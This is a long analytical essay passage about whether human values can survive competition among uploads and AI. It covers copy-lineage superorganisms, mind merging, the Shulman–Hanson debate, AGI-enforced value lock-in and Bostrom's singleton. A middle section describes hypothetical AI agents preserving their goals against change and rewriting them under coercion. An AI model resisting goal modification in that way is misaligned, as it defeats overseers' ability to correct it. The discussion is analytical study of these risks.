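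In a market where wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a lineage outbid uploads who work for themselves. Shulman adds that a superorganism would also be better at protecting inventions. A company that spends heavily on improving a mind has to stop the improved mind from copying itself freely, because extra copies would drive down the wages that repay the investment. Patents might help, but the rewards for piracy would be enormous. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying without legal enforcement, since they want the lineage to profit.

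A country could ban such lineages, but Shulman expects economies of uploads to double every few weeks, so even a small handicap would soon leave the country far behind. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every three weeks and the other every four, the first is about 20 times as large after a year.

In Shulman's most striking example, two powers can each destroy the other completely with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Uploads who care about themselves would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, because it could restore its population from saved states as soon as it had new hardware. Growing back from a tenth of its former size would take a little over three doublings.

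The contrast depends on how the self-interested uploads view backups. An upload with a recent copy in a distant bunker might expect to lose only a few days of memories if it were destroyed, and might be just as willing to fight. But an upload that is content to lose only those memories has already accepted the view of survival that makes deletion tolerable. This suggests that uploads could move towards superorganisms gradually, without anyone deciding to found one.

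### Hamilton's rule for copies

For exact copies among unrelated competitors, r = 1, so Hamilton's condition rB > C becomes B > C, and a disposition to help spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A copy that gives up its place so that two others can run adds a net one copy to its lineage. Between full siblings, the same sacrifice would spread only if it produced more than two extra descendants.

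The rule describes what selection favours, which may differ from what an upload wants. Identical twins also have r = 1, yet most would rather live than die to save two identical siblings. Twins are too rare for humans to have evolved special feelings about them. The first uploads would have ordinary human attitudes to death, so any who were willing to die for their copies would have to come from the few people who already felt that way or be trained to feel it later.

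The rule also assumes that there is room for the extra copies. Suppose a lineage has reached a legal limit of 100 copies. If one copy gives up its place so that another can add three, the lineage has 102 copies for 100 places. It must lose two of them, so it gains nothing. In general, if a is the fraction of the additional copies that displace members of their own lineage, the lineage gains (1 − a)(B − C). With B = 3 and C = 1, it gains two copies if all the displaced are outsiders (a = 0), 0.2 if nine in ten are its own members (a = 0.9), and none if all are its own members (a = 1).

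A copy that accepts help but gives none would do well in such a closed lineage, because it fills places that helpers have given up, much as a tumour grows at the expense of the cells around it. Relatedness no longer protects the helpers either, because r compares the recipient with the rest of the population. It is zero if everyone is a copy of the same woman and help goes to whoever needs it. A superorganism that had defeated all its rivals would be in this position, and its members' loyalty would depend on testing and resets rather than selection.

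### Minds joined by direct links

Copies have to talk to each other, like other workers, unless somebody connects their minds. Sotala (2009) argued in a mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, that competition would push uploads to make such connections. He compared societies with the crew of an airliner. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots overhear it and begin to adjust while the captain is still talking, and if he mishears, the co-pilot can correct him. Sotala inferred that groups that share information faster will beat slower ones. Uploads could connect directly, as the parts of one brain do, and with enough bandwidth they might lose some of their individuality and form hive minds. Families of copies would have a head start, because a method of linking two of them would soon work for all the others, and because members could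 trust one another as they trust themselves.

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) develops this idea further. It defines a coalesced mind as two or more minds merged so that whatever one can consciously recall, the others can too. The paper starts from split brain, the condition that results when surgeons cut the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connecting the brain's two halves. Each half then seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention, so connecting two brains might turn two minds into one. The implant the paper cites as existing technology had only 96 electrodes, about one for every two million fibres. The paper suggests using an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would learn to work with its owner's brain and could then connect to other people's. Two uploads would need only a software connection, though someone would still have to work out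 how to match two differently organised brains.

Merging could solve the problem of trust differently from testing. In a large group, each member is tempted to leave the work to others, even if everyone wants it done. Sotala and Valpola point out that merging minds can make their individual desires the same as their common one and show each other that they are fully committed. They also describe milder forms, such as a teacher who passes memories to a student, or close friends who link up to express loyalty. A light connection could strengthen empathy, since a friend's distress might arrive as directly as one's own, but a complete merger would leave no one else to empathize with.

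The cockpit example also suggests a reason not to merge completely. The co-pilot can correct the captain because she heard the message separately. Two exact copies would tend to mishear the same word, and a merged mind has no one else to check with. Sotala himself warns that tightly connected systems can damage each other, as happens when computer viruses spread.

### Hanson's reply

In his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions whether groups need shared values to get most of these benefits. He reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values are like a small file, as easy to copy as any other. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate values so neatly from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

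Hanson sees this in biology and human organisations. Values agree more closely within a brain than within a family or a species, and more closely within a firm than within a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, we should see more of it on a large scale. Even if copying made it somewhat easier, he would expect groups with shared values to become a bit larger, not to cover the world.

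Specialisation makes the problem worse. If one copy in a lineage becomes a surgeon and another becomes a tax lawyer, there may be no way to combine what they have learned in one mind. If the lineage restarts everyone from the same saved state, it can use only the copy that is best on average, which may be worse than the specialist at each job. Hanson thinks this would greatly slow innovation. He also doubts that engineers can increase loyalty without drawbacks, because genes and culture have been adapting people for loyal teamwork for a very long time. Making people more loyal might make them less mentally agile, for example.

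His main alternative is property, contract and trade. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and die when it can no longer pay for itself. Farmers have long lived under similar terms, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Uploads would need property rights in any case, to stop members of other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would take little extra effort. This would select somewhat for uploads who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to make them devoted to a lineage.

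In a later addition to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in some line of work might be copies of one highly trained upload, and that these copies would agree on values more easily. But he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. Since Shulman's definition sets no minimum size, the two disagree mostly about how large and how devoted these groups would become.

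### Which objections Shulman can meet

Shulman can answer much of the objection about specialists. A lineage can train a surgeon and a lawyer from the same original, then test each and save it as a separate template. Testing a thousand templates at a million dollars each would cost a billion dollars, or one dollar per copy if the lineage runs a billion copies. But a surgeon who returns to her saved state every evening loses what she learned from that day's operations, unless somebody makes and tests a new template. Resets therefore suit short, repetitive tasks much better than research or long friendships with clients.

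The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no nation or firm has ever consisted of copies. An animal's body might be a better comparison. Its cells can number in the trillions and still cooperate closely, largely because they all descend from one fertilised egg and start with the same genes. Starting every worker from one saved state has a similar effect, and a lineage can repeat it daily. So large size alone doesn't rule out close cooperation. But cells do far simpler jobs than surgeons and respond to the body's signals without forming opinions, so the comparison doesn't show that a billion thinking copies would stay united.

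Hanson seems right that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Two identical generals may give conflicting orders because they have received different reports. A commenter on Hanson's post observed that the content of the values matters too. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, the copies share that value but don't form a superorganism. Two copies with the same "values file" have opposite interests if each wants to be the one that survives.

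Hanson argues that contracts can secure much of the gain in an ordinary market, but they need someone to enforce them. A copy that has run out of money may no longer feel bound by what its original agreed to, just as hungry farmers sometimes robbed granaries. Where courts are strong, the police can deal with such copies, and devotion adds little. Shulman's case is much stronger where no court has power over both sides, as in a war between states, or where a copy could escape abroad with a valuable design. There, a promise that members want to keep is worth more than one that needs enforcing. This is also why Shulman thinks superorganisms could help build a world order.

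Small superorganisms therefore seem fairly likely if uploads exist, particularly in armies, police forces and companies with secrets to protect. The case for very large ones is weaker because it depends on how well copies can do complicated work while being regularly reset to an earlier state.

### Which values survive inside

Resetting copies to a saved state can help preserve human values. If the woman with the stew became the template for a lineage, each new copy would begin with her present fondness for her friends, whatever had happened to the previous copies. Gradual drift, which a safety pact might miss, would not carry over from one copy to the next.

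Superorganisms protect values from change within a lineage, but selection would still act between lineages. If one lineage gives away one per cent of its growth in each weekly round and a rival gives away nothing, the rival displaces it in under two decades, as fast as non-sharers displace individual sharers. A superorganism could give away some of its surplus while competing with less productive individuals, but that surplus would disappear once its competitors were also superorganisms.

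Loyalty has the best chance of surviving, because the group selects and tests for it. Unlike most human loyalty, it would have little to do with particular people. Friends are loyal partly because each is irreplaceable to the other, whereas a member of a superorganism has to accept identical workers as replacements for its colleagues.

The practice of sharing would probably survive. Computer time would go to whichever copy could do the most with it, and nobody would hoard. But this would be more like a heart supplying blood to the liver than like giving a gift. Members would not need to be generous as long as they followed a good rule for dividing resources, and the group might stop praising generosity if nobody could imagine keeping anything back.

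Empathy is less likely to survive. Copies could predict each other from their shared past and from records of the software, so they would have less need to imagine how a colleague feels. Strong sympathy might also be a burden for workers who see hundreds of deletions a day. But a lineage that sells nursing or teaching might keep its members' pity as long as editing is too crude to remove it safely. Even then, it would have an incentive to choose templates who don't grieve much.

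Individuality would survive mainly as differences between templates. Each copy would have its own point of view for a few hours, but nothing it learned or came to love after the reset point would last unless the lineage saved it. The woman could cook for her friend every evening and find out every morning, for the first time, that he had lost his job. Looser groups that let copies live for decades would keep much more of what we mean by an individual life, but they would also drift more.

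Outsiders have the least protection. The lineage gains nothing by sparing them pain, and loyalty tests would tend to screen out members with friends elsewhere as security risks. This indifference could extend to war, since Shulman's explanation of why a superorganism might strike first counts only the attacker's losses. Self-interested uploads might be no kinder to foreigners, but fear of retaliation would deter them. A lineage might keep concern for outsiders if its template had it and its founders refused to use tests that would remove it. Shulman recommends something like this, suggesting that people choose and cultivate the first uploads for benevolence.

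### Humans and AI as one individual

Members of a superorganism need not be related. Biologists distinguish fraternal transitions, in which relatives combine, as cells did in the first bodies, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike partners combine. The complex cells of plants and animals arose through an egalitarian transition between two different microbes. In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI might also combine this way.

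In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), researchers describe a scenario in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The early signs they point to are more ordinary: AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people's behaviour shapes AI in turn, and those who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the researchers caution that it is difficult to predict whether such a change would be adaptive.

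A combination of organisms becomes a new individual only if the combination itself reproduces and passes on its traits, as Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Dependence alone isn't enough. An AI service that everybody uses may change which people do well, but it has no offspring. A combination of people and AI could evolve if AI systems reproduced on their own and formed lasting partnerships with people, or if every child received an AI derived from the ones their parents used.

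Inheritance through families would be slow and unreliable under present conditions. Developers replace their models within months, while a human generation lasts about 25 years. A child's assistant would resemble the neighbours' assistants much more than the one the child's parents used when they were young, so selection would have little family resemblance to act on. Society would have to deliberately preserve each family's AI. Rainey thinks governments could engineer such a change by controlling how people behave, and worries about malevolent uses.

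Businesses might get there faster. They already vary and compete, but they rarely produce offspring that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests this could change if an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions. Somebody could then copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a very similar firm. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system. This resembles Shulman's loyalty tests, except that the staff would be ordinary people with no kinship to the firm and no share in its survival.

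The origin of complex cells is a discouraging precedent for the human partner. One of the two microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

Hochberg is less worried by such a change, which he says would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many of life's great transitions the parts lost autonomy but the organisation became more complex and stable. But people have friendships and plans to lose, which cells did not. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also separates the question of what would make a combination of humans and AI a cognitive individual from whether it has some properties of an evolutionary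 one. People could therefore give up much of their independence to a larger organism that had no mind to enjoy the result.

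## Whether values can be fixed by stopping change

A superorganism can hold its members to one set of values, but it still competes with other superorganisms, and that competition can remove any value that puts it at a disadvantage. Halting evolution would avoid this problem. "Halting evolution" has a fairly exact meaning, because biologists largely agree on what selection requires.

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast the variants multiply. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later statement in which Lewontin called them both necessary and sufficient. If each is necessary, fully removing any one stops selection.

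### Removing one condition

In a population of a million uploads, selection could change how common sharing is if 99 per cent shared and the rest didn't, but not if all of them shared equally. They could still differ in their taste in music, as long as it didn't affect how fast they multiplied.

Stopping inheritance would also let them differ in whether they share. Suppose a public office supplies every new upload from a fixed set of 100 templates, 99 of which share. A non-sharer who saves hard can pay for extra newcomers, but 99 in 100 of them will share, so its success doesn't spread its values. The Evolution textbook's *Chapter 17 Notes* point out that selection can occur even without inheritance, since some individuals still reproduce and others don't. But the effect doesn't build up over generations.

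The remaining option is to make everyone reproduce at the same rate. The geneticist Steve Jones claimed that rich countries have nearly done this, because almost all children there now survive. The Uehiro Centre's *If evolution grinds to a halt, we move on* replies that over 60 per cent of embryos die in the first few months after conception, and that religion, education and income affect how many children people have. If genes make some people slightly more inclined to be religious, and religious people have more children, those genes will spread even if every child survives.

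Abundance doesn't stop selection either. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 21, the faster strain will be about 11 times as numerous after a day. Even if copying were banned, wealth could still grow unequally. If two immortal uploads start with equal savings, and one earns 5 per cent a year and the other 4 per cent, the first will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years.

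A partial halt can also make matters worse, because selection acts on several levels at once. Lewontin describes a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles multiply at the expense of normal ones inside the cell. Moulds that contain only the abnormal particles die, which keeps the mutant in check. If selection between moulds stopped, the particles would still compete within each one. Similarly, a law that gave every upload exactly one successor wouldn't stop habits or rented modules from competing inside each upload's mind.

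Values can also change without selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats selection as one causal process among others in evolution, and another is chance. If a town has room for 100 uploads and replaces them at random, one type will eventually fill it even if no type has an advantage. A lone non-sharer among 99 sharers has a one per cent chance of becoming everyone's ancestor. Stopping selection completely would therefore still leave some risk to values, though chance changes a large population very slowly.

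### Copying without errors

Preventing new variants is the most technical of these proposals, and part of it is easy. Suppose a mind's file contains a billion bits and one bit in a thousand goes wrong every month. A single copy collects a million errors in its first month. If the owner keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies are wrong about it. The probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the chance of an error in one copy, or about three in a million. Adding more copies reduces it very quickly.

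| Copies kept | Chance that the majority is wrong about a bit | Wrong bits expected in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | about 3 in a million | about 3,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | about 10 |
| 7 | about 3.5 in 100 billion | about 0.035 |
| 9 | about 1.3 in 10 trillion | about 0.00013 |

An owner who keeps nine copies and repairs all of them every month can expect one wrong bit in more than six centuries. (Real error-correcting codes do this with much less storage.) The repairs matter as much as the copies. If nobody repaired anything for 500 months, nearly a third of the bits in each copy would be wrong, and a majority vote among three copies would get almost a quarter of the bits wrong. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so a majority vote can't correct a bit that a virus changes in all nine.

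Bostrom thinks advanced societies could reduce copying errors to a negligible level. They could check an upload's copy against the original several times before running the copy. They could also make self-copying machines "evolution-proof" by encrypting their controls so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Even people with ordinary bodies could scan embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling genes.

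These methods preserve cruelty as faithfully as kindness. They also make inheritance more exact, and error-free copying is ideal for selection if a population already contains both sharers and non-sharers.

### Agents that protect their goals

An agent might also choose to keep its values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions share it. The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates this in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. When it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it can judge the change only by its present goal. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps that goal.

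*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument mathematically and identifies cases where it fails. A utility function is the rule by which an agent scores outcomes. Suppose an agent scores one point per paperclip and expects to make 1,000, but could rewrite its rule to score one point per pebble on a beach that has a billion of them. If it judges the future by the rule it will have then, it will prefer the rewrite, which scores a billion points instead of 1,000, but if it judges by its current rule, the rewrite is worth almost nothing because nobody will be making paperclips. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to modify oneself is harmless only if the agent foresees what the modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function.

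People don't consistently judge the future by their current values. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala imagines someone on a bad day who adjusts her brain so that she always feels a little better. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent to her, so she adjusts her brain a little more. Like the agent with the pebbles, she gives weight to how satisfied she will be after the change.

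Even an agent that judges correctly may have a reason to change its goal if others respond to what it wants. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives similar cases. An agent might also change its goals without being threatened. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), it might do so to ensure that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

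Competing agents often face threats and attractive bargains, so the desire to preserve one's goals is least reliable under competition, where values most need protection.

### Lasting institutions

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman combined error correction with goal preservation in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years.

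The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and makes every military and police robot obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case somebody destroys one. Because the enforcers will learn and change as they work, the dominant power regularly starts up the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AGIs, so the method doesn't strictly require a single ruler.

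The first step assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If its values depend on the whole network, storing a component labelled "goal" won't preserve them, because the rest of the network determines what that component does.

No regime has ever lasted anything like a million years, but MacAskill replies that past instability needn't continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before settling in a slot. Past rulers died, and they couldn't choose what their successors would want. An uploaded Stalin could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. New inventions have also upset regimes, but they will become rarer if civilisation eventually discovers nearly everything it can. Rivals would matter less if one power ruled everywhere, or if defending a star system turned out to be much easier than conquering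 one.

MacAskill adds that rulers could start with a short period of security. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It takes 17 such steps to pass a million years. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 17 succeed is about 42 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 17 per cent. So the rulers must either be very secure from the beginning or become more secure with each step. MacAskill expects the second, because better technology would reduce both rebellions and mistakes.

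He prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because the rulers in his central scenarios could change course but choose not to. *What is lock-in?* reports a stricter definition from Riedel, under which values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. Finnveden and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a feature is locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. A society that keeps changing, such as one that swings forever between booms and busts, could meet that broader definition.

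MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Roughly, he expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be. He says he isn't confident in this personal judgment. The argument makes lasting control plausible, but those in control could fix almost any values, and the argument gives no reason to expect the ones most people would want to keep.

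### What error-free copying doesn't prevent

In 2004, Bostrom considered preventing unwanted variants and rejected the idea as a "non-starter". He accepted that societies could stop random mutations, but minds also change when they learn, grow up, gain new abilities or meet new ideas. Two perfect copies of the woman with the stew would start with the same fondness for her friends. If one then spent ten years as a nurse and the other spent ten years collecting debts, their sympathies might become very different.

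New combinations are just as hard to control. Suppose an upload rents one module that dulls painful feelings and another that plans its day around whatever feels most urgent. Each may be harmless when tested alone, but together they could lead the upload to ignore a friend in trouble, because his trouble no longer feels urgent. Engineers can test single modules, but testing combinations is much harder, because 1,000 modules form nearly half a million pairs and over 166 million groups of three.

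Bostrom's other objection would hold even if nobody ever changed. Some people would already copy themselves as often as possible and give up leisure to compete better, as Sebastian Hagen said of himself in 2004. Suppose they are only one in a million. With a one per cent advantage in each weekly round of copying, they would make up half the population after about 27 years, and with a ten per cent advantage after a little under three. So besides preventing new variants, somebody would have to remove these people or stop them from multiplying, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

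A society could try to avoid all this by banning enhancement, personal experiments and social reorganisation. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable in itself, citing Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He is right if human values include curiosity, growing up and trying new ways to live, because the ban would destroy those to save the rest. Someone who cared only about preventing misery might still accept the ban as the lesser evil.

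His objection applies to the much wider halt to change that a society would need to keep its values fixed, but not to halting evolution in the narrow sense. A world whose gene frequencies never changed could be as lively as ours. The Uehiro Centre post argues that nobody truly cares about gene frequencies, only about what genes do for people, and that we have no duty to evolve for the good of the species.

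### Fixed words and moral learning

A constitution can keep its wording while people change their minds about what it requires. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" dates from 1791. A year earlier, Congress had made theft punishable by up to 39 lashes, a punishment few American judges would now tolerate.

Starting up the original AGI as interpreter is meant to solve this, and it would prevent some drift. But the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton are a poor example, because in 1791 the two men disagreed over whether the constitution they had both defended allowed a national bank. The original AGI would also face cases its makers never imagined. Suppose the text requires people to help a friend in need, and a dying copy asks for computer time from someone who knew only its original. The AGI would have to decide whether the copy is a friend, and its answer may depend on who describes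 the situation to it.

A halt might also preserve one sense of a value and lose another. Error correction can preserve a disposition, such as the woman's pull towards a friend in trouble, and a constitution can preserve the ideal of generosity. Neither ensures that people will practise generosity, which also requires somebody in need and something to spare.

Fixing both the text and its interpretation would probably stop moral learning as well. If people in 1800 could have done this, they might have made slavery or the exclusion of women from voting permanent. MacAskill worries that moral learning could stop even without a dictator, if parents and engineers design new minds to share the moral views of their time. He starts from Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances as older scientists die and newcomers replace them, and thinks morality may advance the same way.

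Some evidence supports Planck's view. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published about 8 per cent more papers in those scientists' fields. But living people also change their minds. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent 25 years later, which is too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. So a society of immortals might keep learning, though perhaps more slowly.

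How much we would lose by freezing today's values also depends on how good they are. In another 2025 essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately, as the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* puts it. If so, today's values would be very unlikely to lead there by luck. People who think we already know most of what matters would expect to lose less from a freeze, but they would need a good reason for that belief, given how much their ancestors got wrong.

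One compromise is to fix a procedure for revising values and leave the values open. MacAskill says a society could lock in such a procedure. A fixed procedure would allow learning, but people can also write it to block changes to the procedure itself, as when someone chooses to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey him. Lewis's warning about one generation ruling the rest would then apply to whoever wrote the procedure.

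### Whether a halt is sufficient or necessary

Completely ending any one of Lewontin's conditions would stop selection, but preserving human values would also require stopping changes caused by chance, learning, persuasion and self-editing. Stopping selection and all these other changes would end many of the activities that people value.

It is also not generally true that keeping human values requires halting evolution. A value can survive selection if it helps its holders compete or barely disadvantages them. If a value is a real disadvantage, a society could change what competition rewards while leaving people free to vary.

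Weaker measures could still help. Slowing copying delays the decline of sharing in direct proportion. The decline takes less than two decades with weekly rounds of copying, so it would take about nine centuries if the law allowed only one round a year. That would give people time to notice the decline and respond. But the delay would last only as long as every major power observed the limit, since a country that ignored it would soon outgrow the others.

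Protected communities could preserve a way of life without imposing it on others. A community of sharers that owned enough land and computer hardware could maintain its population even as its share of the world shrank. It would need defenders, and it would have to attract or raise as many sharers as it lost. If star systems are easy to defend, such a community might hold one for a very long time. Bostrom would still count the loss of everything outside it as a disaster.

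Reversible steps protect best against mistakes that people can recognise in time. A city could try out a new kind of mind for ten years under a law that expires unless voters renew it, and an upload could keep its old file until it was sure about an edit. Bostrom also supports preventing particular variants, as a secondary measure, where the harm is clear and prevention is ethical and takes few resources, such as by banning powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. But some steps can't be reversed. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, each able to carry an AGI, to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Nobody could catch up with them to correct the values they carried.

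## A singleton that changes what competition rewards

Bostrom would let new kinds of mind arise but change which of them multiply. If people who share lose out because sharing slows their growth, a government can tax those who don't share and give the money to those who do. He calls this modifying the fitness function. He objects to describing the policy as help for the weak and unfit, because a society's laws partly determine who is strong.

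### Taxing maximisers

Suppose every agent produces 100 units of wealth in each round. A eudaemonic agent spends 20 on things it values for their own sake, such as feeding a friend, and reinvests 80 in making more agents like itself. A maximiser, which cares only about multiplying, reinvests all 100. Suppose the maximisers' population therefore grows by 10 per cent a round and the eudaemonic agents' by 8 per cent. If the two groups start at equal size, eudaemonic agents make up about one per cent of the total population after 250 rounds.

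Now a government taxes each maximiser and divides the money equally among the eudaemonic agents. Let x be the eudaemonic share of the population and T the tax on each maximiser. There are (1 − x)/x maximisers for every eudaemonic agent, so each eudaemonic agent receives T(1 − x)/x. The two groups grow equally fast when

100 − T = 80 + T(1 − x)/x,

which gives T = 20x, or a tax rate of 0.2x.

| Eudaemonic share | Tax on each maximiser | Payment to each eudaemonic agent | Amount each agent reinvests |
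|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 98 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 82 |

If eudaemonic agents are a small minority, a two per cent tax pays for nearly all their worthwhile activity, and the economy hardly slows. A large majority requires a higher tax, and the economy then grows much more slowly. The slowdown comes from eudaemonic agents' spending, and as long as the tax doesn't make anyone work less, it only spreads that slowdown evenly.

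Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because he assumes that renting outside modules is the most efficient way to do many jobs. If the tax were 10 per rented module, an upload that saves 30 by renting a language module would keep renting it, while one that saves only 4 would go back to finding its own words. He also sees no need for every part of the economy to favour eudaemonic agents. People benefit from many species that pose no threat to them, and robots without feelings might own property and still make conscious minds richer. The government needs to restrain only agents that would take over the resources eudaemonic agents live on.

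The tax office would still have to tell the two groups apart. If it pays anyone who spends 20 on friends, a maximiser can collect the payment by holding the cheapest party that qualifies, and selection will favour agents that pass the test for the least money. A tax can therefore support generous behaviour more easily than a generous disposition. Inspecting minds might reveal real affection, but officials would need a definition of worthwhile activity, and whoever wrote it would decide which ways of life the state subsidised.

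### Why the market might not do it

Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic lives would pay for them without a tax on investment, though governments don't usually tax investment to get people to enjoy themselves. His three reasons also make him wary of relying on property and free choice: rivals may steal, owners or their heirs may change their minds, and everyone can leave others to pay. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to win. Changes of mind would reduce the number of eudaemonic agents unless at least as many maximisers changed in the other direction.

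Even people who agree on the goal may fail to pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay up to 20 dollars to ensure that playful minds survive, and this costs five million dollars. Five dollars from each person would cover it, but one person's five dollars makes almost no difference to the result, so no one pays. Requiring everyone to pay five dollars would leave each of them 15 dollars better off by their own standards.

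### Selection between countries

These reasons support a tax within one country, and the case for a singleton arises when that country has a rival. Suppose half the agents in a country are eudaemonic and the country applies the 10 per cent tax, so that every agent reinvests 90 and the country grows by 9 per cent a round. Its neighbour consists entirely of maximisers, has no tax and grows by 10 per cent a round. If the two start out the same size, the neighbour is about two and a half times as large after 100 rounds and 96 times as large after 500. If each round lasts a week, 500 rounds take less than ten years.

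As Bostrom puts it, selection has re-emerged at a higher level, now acting between countries instead of between agents within the taxed country. The taxed country might give up its policy long before anyone invaded, because its leaders could see an invasion coming. The country could avoid the problem if worthwhile activity made people more productive, for instance if workers with friends worked better. But then maximisers would make friends too, and the tax would be unnecessary.

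Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can steer evolution, because it has no rivals and can safely grow more slowly. His argument assumes that a richer rival can eventually push a poorer one aside. If richer rivals can't do this, a country whose taxes slow its growth could last indefinitely, although it would own less and less of the world.

Some eudaemonic agents might also survive a world without secure property by joining alliances, which Bostrom expects to include maximisers too. Ecology suggests that the less efficient kind would die out in a general war over resources, but this may not apply to minds, which can form alliances as plants can't. Advanced minds might scan one another's motives and commit themselves permanently to a side. Coalitions would compete for recruits before anyone knew which would win, so some eudaemonic agents could demand guaranteed security as a condition of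 joining, and their coalition would have to honour that guarantee if it won.

Bostrom calls this route a costly and risky detour. It would waste wealth on weapons, probably kill many of those involved, and protect only the eudaemonic agents that had chosen the winning side. The victorious alliance would itself be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

### What a singleton could look like

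In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space were within reach.

A democratic world republic would qualify as a singleton, as would a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code might qualify. If a code tells its followers to give one another better terms in trade, then once most traders follow it, the others lose business by staying out and have a selfish reason to join. A singleton could also do very little. A machine might guarantee security and otherwise leave people to run their own lives, so that they hardly noticed it.

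This definition is so broad that almost anything able to change what competition rewards everywhere, and to keep its position, would count as a singleton. The claim that only a singleton can steer evolution is therefore easier to defend than it seems. It is much harder to show that a tolerable one could come into existence and last.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further, calling a world government "inevitable", according to the essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). But Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny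 part of the time the Earth can still support life.

One country might also become powerful enough to conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about one per cent to about 15 per cent. China and the United States each have roughly 15 per cent already, and a similar acceleration in growth might take either of them to 95 per cent. But if several countries accelerated at the same time, the balance between them might hardly change.

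### Shulman's inspectors

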